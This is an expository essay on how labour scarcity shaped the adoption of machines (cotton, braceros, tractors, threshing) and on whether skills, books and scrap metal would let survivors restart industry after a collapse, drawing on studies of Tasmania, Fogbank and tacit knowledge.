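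The way planters hired people also slowed their switch to machines. They needed many workers to pick cotton in the autumn and often secured them with year-long contracts. A tractor that saved work in the spring was worth little to a planter who was already supporting the same families until the harvest. Slaveholders with idle workers in the slack months had faced a similar calculation.

The study's main weakness is that the flood destroyed equipment as well as driving workers away, and planters might have replaced what they lost with newer models. But replacement would have produced an immediate jump that faded as other counties renewed their own equipment, whereas the gap between flooded counties and the others kept widening. Hornbeck and Naidu also checked whether land near rivers was changing faster anyway. In other southern states, counties within 50 kilometres of a major river did not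 lose Black residents or gain farm equipment relative to counties further away. However, they had no county figures for wages, and differences in later decades are more likely to have had other causes.

The population of the flooded counties hardly changed, because white people moved in. Planters had lost their cheapest workers, who had few alternatives, and had to manage with more expensive ones. The flood is therefore a good test of whether cheap labour delays machines, but not of what happens when most people die. The flood did not make planters richer. Land values did not rise immediately, which helps explain why planters had tried so hard to keep their workers.

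### The end of the bracero programme

From 1942, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican men, called braceros, for a season at a time. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. The American government ended it on the last day of 1964 to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, searched government archives for the number of braceros in each state. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in 1955, and about a third on average. The researchers compared these states with others that had few braceros or none. Using a model, they predicted that losing a third of the workers would raise wages by about 13 per cent if farmers kept the same methods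 and crops, or by 3 per cent if farmers could also buy more of the equipment they already used. Wages rose after 1964, but no faster in the states that had lost braceros than in those that had none.

The economist Philip Martin (2024), by contrast, calls 1965 a year of transition to higher farm wages. He notes that the United Farm Workers union won a 40 per cent rise in 1966, which took the pay of table grape pickers from $1.25 an hour to $1.75. Both accounts can be true. Grape pickers and others did get more, but California farm wages as a whole rose at almost the same rate as the national average in those two years, so the general increase can be explained without the loss of the braceros.

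Machines can explain why a shortage of workers had so little effect on wages. Suppose a harvester is worth buying once wages pass $1.50 an hour. When workers become scarce, wages rise to $1.50 and some growers buy harvesters. This frees their workers for other growers, so wages stay at about $1.50 until everyone who can use a harvester has one. A shortage can therefore lead to many more machines without much of a rise in wages, provided that the machine is already on sale. (This does not rescue Allen's account of the timing of the jenny. Before the 1760s there was no working spinning machine to hold hand spinners' pay down.)

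Tomatoes for canning and sauce fit this explanation best. Machines picked about half of one per cent of California's crop in 1961, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*, then 20 per cent in 1965 and 70 per cent in 1966. De la Peña (2013) reports that the share was 95 per cent by 1968. Ohio also grew tomatoes but had hardly used braceros, and machine picking did not jump there in the same way. However, Ohio is the only other state with figures, and a good machine had only just become available to California's growers, so some of them would probably have bought it even if the braceros had stayed.

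Growers of some other crops had no machine to buy. In the states that had relied on braceros, production of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers fell relative to other states and stayed lower. *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (Working Immigrants, 2017) summarises an older estimate that winter melon production fell by 23 per cent and wages rose by 67 per cent. A single crop is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect where growers could not replace pickers and instead paid more, grew less or planted something else.

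Braceros did not simply become illegal workers when the programme ended. Mexican records show almost every bracero who left for the United States in 1964 went home the same year. The Border Patrol caught only slightly more people in the years immediately after the programme ended than it had before.

The main weakness is that the estimates are imprecise. Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis for *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"*. They got the same results and found no strong reason to reject them, but warned that the margins of error were too wide to show that the effect was precisely zero. The estimates are less precise for jobs than for wages. For a state that lost a third of its seasonal workers, the published figures imply a fairly narrow range for the change in wages, from −4.5 to +1.8 per cent. For the number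 of American seasonal workers, one version of the analysis gives a range from a fall of 39 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent.

*Visa Regulations, Agricultural Employment, and Productivity* (Valencia, 2025) examines a rise in the price of labour instead of a fall in the number of workers. American farms that hire foreigners on the seasonal H-2A visa must pay a minimum hourly wage that varies by region. The paper compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 2002 and 2022. Where the visa wage was 1 per cent higher, farm machinery was worth 1.2 per cent more, but farms had no more machines and employed no fewer people. The farms may have bought better machines.

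The same study found that a 1 per cent higher visa wage raised crop sales by 4.6 per cent, which more expensive labour seems unlikely to do by itself. The government bases the visa wage on what farm workers in the region earned the year before, so a farming boom could raise the visa wage, sales and spending on machinery together. Comparing neighbouring counties reduces this problem but may not remove it.

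### Did inventors respond too?

San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, tested whether the loss of the braceros led to the invention of new machines as well as the adoption of existing ones. San used a computer to search American patents for the names of crops. Between 1948 and 1985, inventors in the United States obtained 2,563 patents for harvesting and mowing that mentioned at least one of 16 crops. Foreigners did 55 per cent of the seasonal work on lettuce in 1964 but only 2 per cent of the work on tobacco. If expensive labour directs invention, patents for lettuce should have increased relative to patents for tobacco.

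Patents for the crops that had relied most on braceros rose sharply after 1964 and stayed high for more than 15 years. The effect was stronger for labour-intensive tasks. Acemoglu's theory had left open whether a shortage of workers would encourage or discourage invention, and here it encouraged it. San also found that crops with a higher value of production had more patents in general, which supports the theory's other claim, that inventors prefer large markets.

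San's method compares crops with one another, so it cannot show whether the total number of inventions rose or engineers merely switched from tobacco to lettuce. It also counts patents, which do not show that a working machine was built. Farm values fell further in the counties that had depended on braceros, so the new inventions did not make up for the lost workers.

Sweden offers a test on a whole economy, because a large part of its population left for the United States in the nineteenth century. Emigrants might have come from places that were already unusual, so *Mass Migration and Technological Change* (Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz, 2022) studies emigration caused by bad luck. Frost in the growing season ruined harvests and pushed people to emigrate, but leaving was easier from districts near an emigration port. The paper therefore compares districts that had similar frosts but were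 at different distances from a port.

In Sweden, more emigration led to more patents. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, quotes an estimate from an early version of the study that 10 per cent more emigration between 1867 and 1900 raised patenting in the same area by 6 per cent between 1900 and 1914. Farms and industry also came to use more capital for each worker. Another early version, *Mass Migration, Cheap Labor, and Innovation*, reported higher wages for unskilled farm workers. Uppsala University's *Economic effects of mass migration* (2022) reports that invention increased most in the sectors that emigrants had left. Invention responded to emigration from elsewhere in the country as well as to local emigration, which suggests that inventors had the national market in mind.

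Emigrants also sent home letters and money, and some returned with American skills, so scarce labour may not be the only reason for the extra patents. The statistics may also be unreliable. Karadja and Prawitz used a similar method in 2019 to study how emigration affected Swedish politics. Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022) summarises a comment in which the economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom found that those results did not hold up under different control variables, a more suitable measure of emigration and a stricter calculation of the margin of error. Nobody has shown that the patent results fail in the same way, but they should be given the same checks.

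### Why farmers kept their horses

American farmers had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1910 and took about fifty years to replace most of them with tractors. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether farmers might have been right to wait. Economists had often blamed such delays on ignorance, lack of credit or resistance to change. In the paper's model, every farmer chooses the cheapest method each year, and tractors still spread about as slowly as they really did. In an earlier version of the paper, the three factors that mattered were wages, the quality of tractors, and the price of horses and mules.

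Suppose a farm's horses cost $400 a year, including feed and a share of their price, and the year's work with them takes 200 days of labour. A tractor costs $600 a year and does the same work in 100 days. The tractor costs $200 more but saves 100 days, so it is worth buying when a day's labour costs more than $2.

| Situation | Break-even wage per day |
|---|---|
| Original example | $2.00 |
| A better tractor does the work in 50 days | $1.33 |
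| Horses become cheaper and cost $300 a year | $3.00 |
| The tractor cannot do every job, so the farmer keeps half the horses and saves only 50 days | $8.00 |
| The farmer already owns the horses, cannot sell them, and spends $250 a year on feed | $3.50 |

Early tractors could plough and help to harvest grain, but they could not work between rows of growing crops such as maize, because their wheels were a fixed distance apart and crushed the plants. *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology* concludes that a maize farmer could not have replaced horses with one of these tractors "at any price". By the 1930s, manufacturers had developed a general-purpose tractor that could also work between the rows, and a farmer who bought one could sell all the horses.

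The switch from horses to tractors depended on wages as well as on better tractors. Stokey (2018) points out in *Technology Diffusion* that the price of a tractor of given quality fell most sharply in the early years, yet most farmers still did not buy one. Wages were roughly constant until 1930 and then fell slightly. They rose steeply in the 1940s, which made horses more expensive to use than tractors because horses needed more hours of human work. Horse prices also tend to fall when some farmers stop buying horses, which gives the remaining farmers more reason to keep them.

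Many farmers also owned healthy horses. Even if nobody had bought a young horse after 1925, some horses would still have been working in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode allow for this in *Reshaping the Landscape* by looking at what farmers bought when they needed a replacement. By that measure, farmers shifted to tractors much faster than it appears from the number of horses on farms.

Manuelli and Seshadri's study compares history with a model and has no comparison group. A good fit shows that the delay can be explained without ignorance or poor credit, but both may still have played a part. The Second World War also changed much more than farm wages in the 1940s. Even so, the tractor is a clear example of animals holding back a machine in a rich country. American farmers had heard of tractors and could buy fuel and spare parts, yet many still did better with horses for decades.

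### The machines already existed

Most of the research behind California's tomato harvester was done in the decades before the bracero programme ended and workers became scarce. A hand picker can return to a field several times and take only the ripe fruit. A machine cuts the whole plant once, so the tomatoes must ripen together and be tough enough to handle. Miyao and Hartsough (2010) explain that Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, had begun selecting such plants long before the shortage, and that by 1949 the university's engineers were working with the breeding programme on a harvester. A manufacturer was selling one by 1961. The end of the bracero programme gave growers a reason to buy it and gave engineers a deadline.

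Cotton planters in the flooded counties had expensive labour for about twenty years before they could buy a practical mechanical picker. Machines could pick cotton in the 1920s, but not well enough for most farms. According to Clemens and colleagues, farmers also needed taller plants whose bolls opened at the same time, chemicals to kill the weeds that got mixed in with the cotton, and gins that could clean machine-picked cotton. These were not in place until the late 1940s. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood affected too small an area to have encouraged anyone to invent a practical picker.

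The patent studies come closer to showing that scarce labour causes invention. But the inventors in them could buy engines, steel and machine tools, and copy designs from other industries. Survivors of a collapse might have none of these.

England was at a much earlier stage of industrialisation during the wars with Napoleon. At the peak, between 10 and 14 per cent of its men served in the armed forces. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) compared places in England that lost many men to service with places that lost few. Farmers had traditionally paid labourers to thresh grain in winter by beating it with flails. A threshing machine needed far fewer people, so it became more attractive when young men were away at sea.

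Places with heavy recruitment did adopt more labour-saving machines. Recruiters might have preferred districts where work was already scarce, so Voth and colleagues used the fact that the navy took more men from places near coasts that warships could reach easily. Such places may also have had more trade, and therefore more money for machines of every kind, but trade alone hardly explains why they did not also adopt more of the technologies that saved no labour.

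The labour shortage had a larger effect where more people had mechanical skills. So expensive labour and skilled mechanics, the rival explanations of Britain's industrialisation, seem to have reinforced each other.

Even this shortage did not start the Industrial Revolution. The main spinning machines and Watt's steam engine for driving machinery already existed when Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793.

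## Skills that were lost, and whether books and objects restore them

English farmers could replace missing threshing workers with machines partly because many districts had people who knew how to build and repair them. After a collapse, the surviving mechanics would eventually die, and the next generation would know only what those mechanics had taught it and what it could work out from books and old machines. Some small societies seem to have lost useful skills in this way, though archaeologists disagree about how often it happened and why.

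### How a small group can lose a difficult skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains such losses with a mathematical model. In the model, each generation learns a craft by copying the most skilled person in the previous one. Most learners end up worse than this teacher, but a few end up better, through luck or experiment, and the best learner teaches the next generation. A large group will probably produce someone who surpasses the teacher, but a small group may not, in which case the next teacher is slightly worse than the last.

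Two numbers describe each skill. The typical learner falls short of the teacher by α, and β measures how much learners differ from one another. If N people learn from the same pool, then in each generation:

change in average skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if N is larger than e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup> and declines if N is smaller. The constant 0.577 comes from the shape of the curve Henrich chose for learners' results.

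| α ÷ β | Learners who surpass the teacher | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 83 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 620 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,500 |

A skill is hardest to keep when learners fall far short of the teacher and make similar mistakes. If their attempts vary widely, a few may match or surpass the teacher by luck.

Henrich estimated that Tasmania, with about 4,000 people, had some 800 learners for any one craft, after leaving out children, old people and whichever sex did not practise it. By the same reasoning, a settlement of 10,000 survivors would have about 2,000 learners, enough to keep a skill with an α/β ratio of 8 but not one with a ratio of 9. But Henrich did not measure α or β for any real craft, so we don't know which row of the table applies to a craft such as blacksmithing.

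### Did Tasmania lose its tools?

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and cut them off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, such as boomerangs, nets, barbed fishing spears and ground-edge axes.

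Bone tools provide the clearest evidence of a loss. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the site about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians had probably used some of them to make warm clothes. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians hung wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease on their bare skin, while people in the south of the mainland wore snug possum-skin cloaks. Tasmanian stone tools, which Henrich considers easier to learn to make, kept improving slightly.

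Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and the islanders later refused fish when Europeans offered it. This may not show that they had forgotten how to fish. The archaeologist Bassett thinks the older bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich accepts that the question is open and says the argument does not depend on the answer.

Some researchers think Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their climate. Henrich's counterexample is Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is further south and has similar winds and vegetation. People there made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools, and also had fishing nets, harpoons and sewn bark canoes. Their population was at least twice that of Tasmania, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

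Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians definitely stopped making. They were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, mined ochre, and built waterproof shelters and bark canoes. On Henrich's model, they should have lost the harder skills first. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women often had to tow while swimming.

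In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), Dwight Read argues that Tasmanian tools were good enough for the jobs people had to do. On this view, people are more likely to drop a skill because they have changed how they get food than because they have run out of experts to copy.

The critics make the stronger case about loss. Mainland Australians may have invented many of their tools after the rising sea cut Tasmania off, so Tasmanians may never have had those tools to lose. A small, isolated population might still invent less, as Henrich's model implies, but that is a different danger from forgetting how to make the tools it already has.

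### Tests in other societies and in the laboratory

If Henrich is right, larger populations should generally have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this while allowing for at least one other cause, such as the risk of food shortages. A study of 10 groups in Oceania and another of 45 small-scale farming and herding societies supported Henrich. The other six studies found no effect of population size.

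Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had more varied and complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. But among hunter-gatherers, according to *Expanding the causal menu*, environmental risk predicts toolkits better than population density does. The farming results are more relevant to reindustrialisation, which would need farmers. Vaesen and colleagues point out, however, that larger societies also have more specialists, who improve by practising one craft all day. So a link between population and tools may have little to do with how often gifted learners appear.

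In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that most of the negative studies had counted the wrong people. The model depends on how many people share knowledge, and a small band that often meets its neighbours can learn from all of them. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test until somebody measures those contacts.

The two sides also disagree about who teaches whom. Vaesen and colleagues argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size would not matter if they learned from nobody else. Henrich and colleagues answer that young people first learn from their parents and later copy anyone who is clearly better. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, boys learn to hunt from great elephant hunters. In Henrich's equations, copying the best person only some of the time slows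 the change in skill but does not change the number of learners needed. That result assumes children match their parents' skill on average. If they also lose some skill when copying their parents, the group would have to be larger.

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 with a computer game. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes how players watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net and then tried to draw one. The game scored each design by how much food it would catch. Players worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for 15 rounds, and after each round they saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most players began with worse tools than those in the video, but the two largest groups ended with the best.

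Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the right level of analysis depends on the question. A group of 16 has more chances than a pair to produce one excellent net, even if its average player is no better. Survivors may need only one excellent toolmaker, if others can learn from that person or buy the tools.

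In another experiment, people made paper planes after seeing the work of earlier participants. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, the planes flew further over successive generations when each person could copy one predecessor, but did not improve when each could copy two or four. People may have had too much to remember. Both experiments used tasks that take minutes to learn, so they are weak evidence about crafts that take years.

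### The canoe builders of the Torres Islands

Whether a skill survives may depend less on the size of the population than on how many people practise it. In a 1912 essay, *The Disappearance of Useful Arts*, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that people in the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, no longer built canoes, even though canoes would have been useful to them. Rivers thought that the craft had belonged to a small number of specialists and had ended when they died. Canoe building in the region also involved religious rites, so other islanders may have thought that carpentry alone was not enough to make a canoe.

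Rodriguez writes that the loss trapped the islanders. That seems too strong, since a photograph by Beattie (1906), in *Bamboo raft and paddlers, Torres Islands [Vanuatu]* shows them with a long raft of lashed bamboo. The raft was worse than their earlier boats, but they could still go out on the water.

An industrial society has far more specialists than the Torres Islands did, but they work in far more trades. Suppose one person in 10,000 knows a particular trade, and 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, as in Rodriguez's example. If the survivors were a random sample, about 500 groups would include at least one specialist in that trade and about 300 would have none. A group without a specialist could send an apprentice to a group that had one, if the roads were safe and it could spare the labour. But the survivors would not be a random sample, because subsistence farmers would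 be more likely to survive than chemical engineers.

### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

Even a rich country with archives and laboratories can lose a manufacturing skill. The United States made a classified warhead material called Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. It needed more in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and delayed it by at least a year.

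The agency did learn to make Fogbank again, but it had trained scientists, a large budget, old warheads that contained the material, and staff who knew that their predecessors had succeeded. Better records would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original workers had not understood everything that made their process work, so they could not have written it all down.

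Secrecy makes Fogbank an extreme case. Few people had ever worked on it, and no foreign company or university could publish a description. People in many countries know how to make cement or bicycles, so a catastrophe would be less likely to kill everyone who does.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded that designing nuclear weapons depended on judgement that people acquired through experience and from older colleagues. They drew on interviews with designers and the history of weapons programmes. If all design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, they argued, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons, and a later programme would have to reinvent part of the work rather than copy it.

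They drew on research by Harry Collins, who had studied British laboratories that tried to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. The laboratories had professional physicists and modern equipment, so a villager with a textbook would presumably do worse. But somebody had built the first such laser without a teacher, so people can recover tacit knowledge after its practitioners die, though they must repeat some of the original trial and error.

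### How many books would survive?

Survivors of a modern collapse would have much more to read than any earlier people who lost a skill. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide. About 900,000 are in countries without nuclear weapons, and about 700,000 of those are in countries that also have no nuclear-armed ally. Many books would probably survive even a very destructive nuclear war.

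Damp, fire and insects would destroy many books after a collapse. Books and microfilm can last for centuries in a dry climate, and Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. This is an optimistic estimate of how many collections would last, because a country with a desert may keep most of its libraries in its wetter cities. Many libraries are also small and have few technical books. Still, one good engineering library in each region might be enough if people could copy its contents.

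James Conant, the president of Harvard University, considered preparing for such a loss after the Second World War. He asked the university's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the printed record of civilisation and burying perhaps ten copies around the United States. Metcalf drew up a rough plan to film 500,000 volumes, or about 250 million pages. They dropped the idea because news of it might cause panic, and because they expected libraries in university towns to escape direct hits. Metcalf later worked to build up large collections in the southern hemisphere.

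A person can read microfilm with a lens and a light. Much of today's technical knowledge is in computer files, which would be useless without working computers and electricity.

Surviving books are also useful only if people can read them. Rodriguez expects formal education to vanish almost completely if society falls back to pre-industrial conditions, though she thinks people would still pass on knowledge in speech and writing. A family that needs its children in the fields may see little point in teaching them to read, let alone in a foreign language. If literacy died out in a region for a century, its people might have to learn to read from outsiders before they could use their own library.

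### Skills that text carries well and badly

Germ theory, the knowledge that microbes cause many diseases, is among the easiest things to preserve in writing, and even a few pages on hygiene could help survivors save a great many lives. A doctor in 1800 could have boiled water or washed with soap, but did not know why it mattered. Rodriguez thinks that simple measures like sanitation and handwashing, together with antibiotics, explain much of the rise in life expectancy from about 35 years in 1800 to more than 70 today.

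| Skill | What a book can explain | What the reader still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing infection | Why to boil water, wash hands and keep latrines away from wells | Very little |
| Treating dehydration from diarrhoea | How much sugar and salt to add to clean water | Very little |
| Rotating crops | Which crops restore the soil, and in what order to plant them | What suits the local soil and weather |
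| Making penicillin | Which mould to grow and what the drug does | How to extract and purify it reliably |
| Forging a ploughshare | The order of the steps | How hot metal looks and feels when it is ready |
| Cutting an accurate screw | The shape of the thread and the design of the lathe | How to make accurate parts without accurate tools |

Rodriguez doubts that people could easily learn the tacit parts of medicine or science from books. She still thinks they could learn the most useful knowledge fairly easily, and more likely than not a good deal of advanced science too. But she acknowledges that she may be overestimating how much people could relearn from books and objects, or missing some critical skill that neither can teach. She also expects small groups to lose tacit knowledge as Henrich describes, until their populations grow.

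Some evidence suggests that books can teach practical metalwork. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. A seven-volume series explains how, and other people have since done the same. This is more encouraging than Collins's study of lasers, but the books' readers grew up around machines and could buy a drill bit or ask a mechanic when they got stuck. A better test would be to give the books to people who had never seen a lathe.

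Precision manufacture is near the other end of the scale. On a screw-cutting lathe, a long threaded rod called a lead screw moves the cutting tool along the spinning metal at a steady rate. If the lead screw is uneven, every screw the lathe cuts will be uneven too, so a toolmaker needs one accurate screw to make another. Rodriguez reports that the first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, and she advises survivors to look for an old lead screw, which they could use to cut many new ones.

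### What people can learn from an object

A lead screw is valuable because people who could not have made it can use it to reproduce its accuracy. Other objects mainly show people what to make. Henrich and colleagues mention Netsilik hunters in the Arctic who copied the design of early European explorers' saws in antler. They did not need to know how to make steel, because the useful part was the shape, which they already had the skill to carve.

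Copying an object is much harder when its useful properties are invisible. Measuring a steel spring doesn't show how the maker heated and cooled it. Roman concrete walls stood for centuries, but people could not tell by looking at them how the builders had mixed the mortar.

Most modern objects also depend on many others. Long Now, an American foundation that promotes long-term thinking, describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials. He smelted ore and made plastic, and the finished toaster worked for about thirty seconds. The writer Kevin Kelly gives the simpler example of a toolmaker who needs a hammer to make a saw blade and a saw to cut the hammer's wooden handle. Survivors with a few old saws and hammers could start at once, whereas people with only a book would first have to make cruder versions of both.

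Someone who understands the principle can sometimes improvise the missing parts. Prisoners of war in the Second World War built radio receivers with coils wound on toilet-roll tubes and capacitors made from foil and newspaper. They used a rusty razor blade and a pencil point in place of the usual mineral crystal. But they often had to salvage the earphone, and they already knew how a radio worked. Someone who had never heard of radio would be unlikely to think of combining a razor blade and a pencil to build a receiver.

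### Knowing that a thing can be done

An inventor who knows that a machine once worked has reason to spend more on trying to build it. Suppose an attempt costs £500 and success would be worth £2,000. If the inventor thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that such a machine is possible, the attempt is worth at most £100 on average. If a picture in an old book shows that the machine is possible, without explaining how it works, and the inventor now has an even chance of building one, the attempt is worth £1,000, which justifies the expense.

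Knowing what worked also helps people avoid dead ends. Early engineers did not know which of many possible engines would become practical, but their successors could start with one that had. The advantage is smaller when the difficulty lies in the details. Several countries took longer than the United States to build their first nuclear weapon, even though they already knew one could work. They also had fewer resources, so that knowledge may still have helped them.

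Survivors who knew how to build a spinning machine might not do so for several generations if hand spinners worked for so little that the machine would be unprofitable. By the time wages rose, there may be nobody left who remembered how to make the rollers and gears. A settlement that wanted to keep those skills would have to find other work for its metalworkers in the meantime, such as repairing pumps and mills, so that they could earn a living and train apprentices.

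## Metal, machines and fuel left for a second start

Metalworkers who repaired pumps and mills for a living would have plenty of steel. The world used 1.8 billion tons of it in 2019, according to the journalist Chivers. If 80 million people survived a collapse, that would be more than 22 tons each. With 99 per cent of it rusted away or out of reach, the remaining 225 kilograms per person would still be about as much iron as Song China made per person in two centuries, even at Hartwell's figure of 115,000 tonnes a year.

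How long steel stays useful depends mostly on its thickness and the weather. Rodriguez thinks some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years, but that is likely only for thick pieces or in very dry places. In a damp climate, a car body can rust through in a few decades, while a railway rail may still have a sound core after centuries.

Rodriguez estimates that reinforced concrete buildings last several hundred years, brick ones up to a hundred and wooden ones a few decades. In the endnotes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill writes that reinforced concrete starts to degrade after only twenty years. Both can be right, because a building can begin to decay early and still take centuries to fall apart. Water and air slowly reach the steel bars inside the concrete, the bars rust and swell, and the concrete cracks and lets in more water. In the meantime, blacksmiths can collect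 steel bars from ruined tower blocks.

Engines would fail sooner. Rodriguez expects survivors to keep vehicles running for decades, perhaps indefinitely, with parts and tyres from abandoned ones. "Indefinitely" seems too hopeful. Tyres perish even when unused, rubber trees grow in only a few tropical regions, and a new piston has to fit its cylinder very closely.

Fuel is less of a problem for a small number of engines. Petrol and diesel spoil in storage, but an engine can run on alcohol or wood gas. For wood gas, the driver heats wood in a closed stove with too little air to burn it completely, and pipes the resulting carbon monoxide and hydrogen to the engine. Many Europeans drove this way during the world wars. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) also suggests running some machines on gasified wood.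 In the paper's worst case, however, the catastrophe destroys all unshielded electronics, so a modern car would not start, though an old diesel tractor might.

Generators are easier to improvise. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating ones from car alternators and used rivers to turn them. Rodriguez also describes a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 6 kilowatts, after researchers fitted it with a generator. That would light a village and run its workshop, but Rodriguez estimates that one average European's lifestyle uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

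Solar panels have no moving parts and lose around half a per cent of their output each year, so a panel that stayed dry inside could still drive a small pump after several decades. The batteries and electronics connected to it would fail much sooner. Survivors could not make new panels for a very long time, because the cells need extremely pure silicon.

### From scrap to a lathe

Iron ore is mostly iron combined with oxygen, so a smelter has to burn fuel to remove the oxygen as well as to melt the metal. Scrap is easier to use because the oxygen, the hardest part, has already been removed. Chivers cites the energy researcher Vaclav Smil's figure of 25 gigajoules for a ton of steel. Melting a ton of cold scrap would take only about 1.4 gigajoules if no heat escaped, though a crude furnace wastes most of its heat. A smith can often use scrap without melting it, for example by heating a lorry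 spring until it glows orange and hammering it into a blade or the edge of a plough.

Scrap's advantage over ore is greatest for aluminium. Extracting aluminium from ore takes a huge electric current, which few survivors could supply. But an old saucepan or engine casing melts at about 660 °C, which a charcoal fire with bellows easily reaches.

A workshop could begin with a bucket lined with clay and sand as a furnace, some charcoal and a heap of scrap aluminium. To cast a machine part, a worker presses a wooden model of it into damp sand, lifts the model out and pours molten metal into the hollow. A few such castings can form the frame of a small lathe.

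The frame needs a flat surface for the tool to slide along, and a worker can make one without having a flat surface to copy. The worker takes three metal plates, coats one with dye, presses it against another and scrapes down the spots where the dye rubs off. The worker repeats this with each pair until all three plates fit one another, which they can do only if all three are flat. Two plates aren't enough, because a hollow plate can fit a bulging one.

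If the builder also salvages a lead screw from an abandoned lathe, the new lathe can cut accurate threads and make parts for a drill and a milling machine. Rodriguez describes a similar progression in pottery. Survivors could build a simple kiln from bricks fired over wood, use it to fire better bricks, and build a better kiln from those.

Scrap would eventually run short. If each remelting loses 5 per cent of the metal, about half is gone after thirteen rounds. That would take 130 years if people remelted their tools every ten years, or 650 years if the tools lasted fifty. Rust would destroy more. Collecting scrap also takes work, because old cars and pipes are scattered across a continent rather than concentrated in one place like the ore in a mine. Denkenberger and colleagues list exhausted minerals among the reasons a civilisation might not recover, but note that landfills would contain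 minerals.

### Materials that scrap cannot replace

Much of the phosphorus that farmers spread on their fields washes away. On a small scale, survivors could replace it with crushed bone. Treating the bone with sulphuric acid makes the phosphorus easier for plants to absorb, but the acid is made from sulphur, and Rodriguez reports that most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur has gone. Survivors would have to get sulphur by roasting pyrite, a common mineral of iron and sulphur, and that takes more chemistry. Large-scale farming would need phosphate rock from mines. Rodriguez expects this to last for several centuries, and if so, a shortage is more likely to slow recovery than to stop it. Potassium fertiliser also comes from mineral deposits, but small amounts are easy to get from wood ash.

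### Why Hiroshima is a poor guide

Hiroshima's quick recovery after 1945 is weak evidence of how fast survivors could put any of this to use. MacAskill acknowledges in his endnotes that he chose strikingly fast examples. Some of the services that returned within days had been outside the blast area, and others ran at a much reduced level. The Bank of Japan's branch let people withdraw money soon after the bombing, but most of its records had burned, so the staff had to trust customers about how much they had deposited. Large parts of the city were still in ruins years later.

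The bank could work on trust because its notes were still accepted in the rest of Japan, and the city could get steel from there too. After a global collapse, a town could salvage rails from a neighbouring town, but nobody would be making new ones.

### Dartnell's argument about heat

Lewis Dartnell thinks fuel would be a serious obstacle. The central question of his Aeon essay *Out of the Ashes* (April 2015) is whether a society starting again on a planet "stripped of its fossil fuel deposits" could have its own industrial revolution (quoted in No Tech Magazine, *Can We Reboot Civilisation Without Fossil Fuels?*, 2015). People have already used what he calls "the most easily drainable crude oil" (quoted in Lall, *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, 2015). Dartnell also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a second start would have to follow a different path from the first,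 partly because cheap energy would be harder to get.

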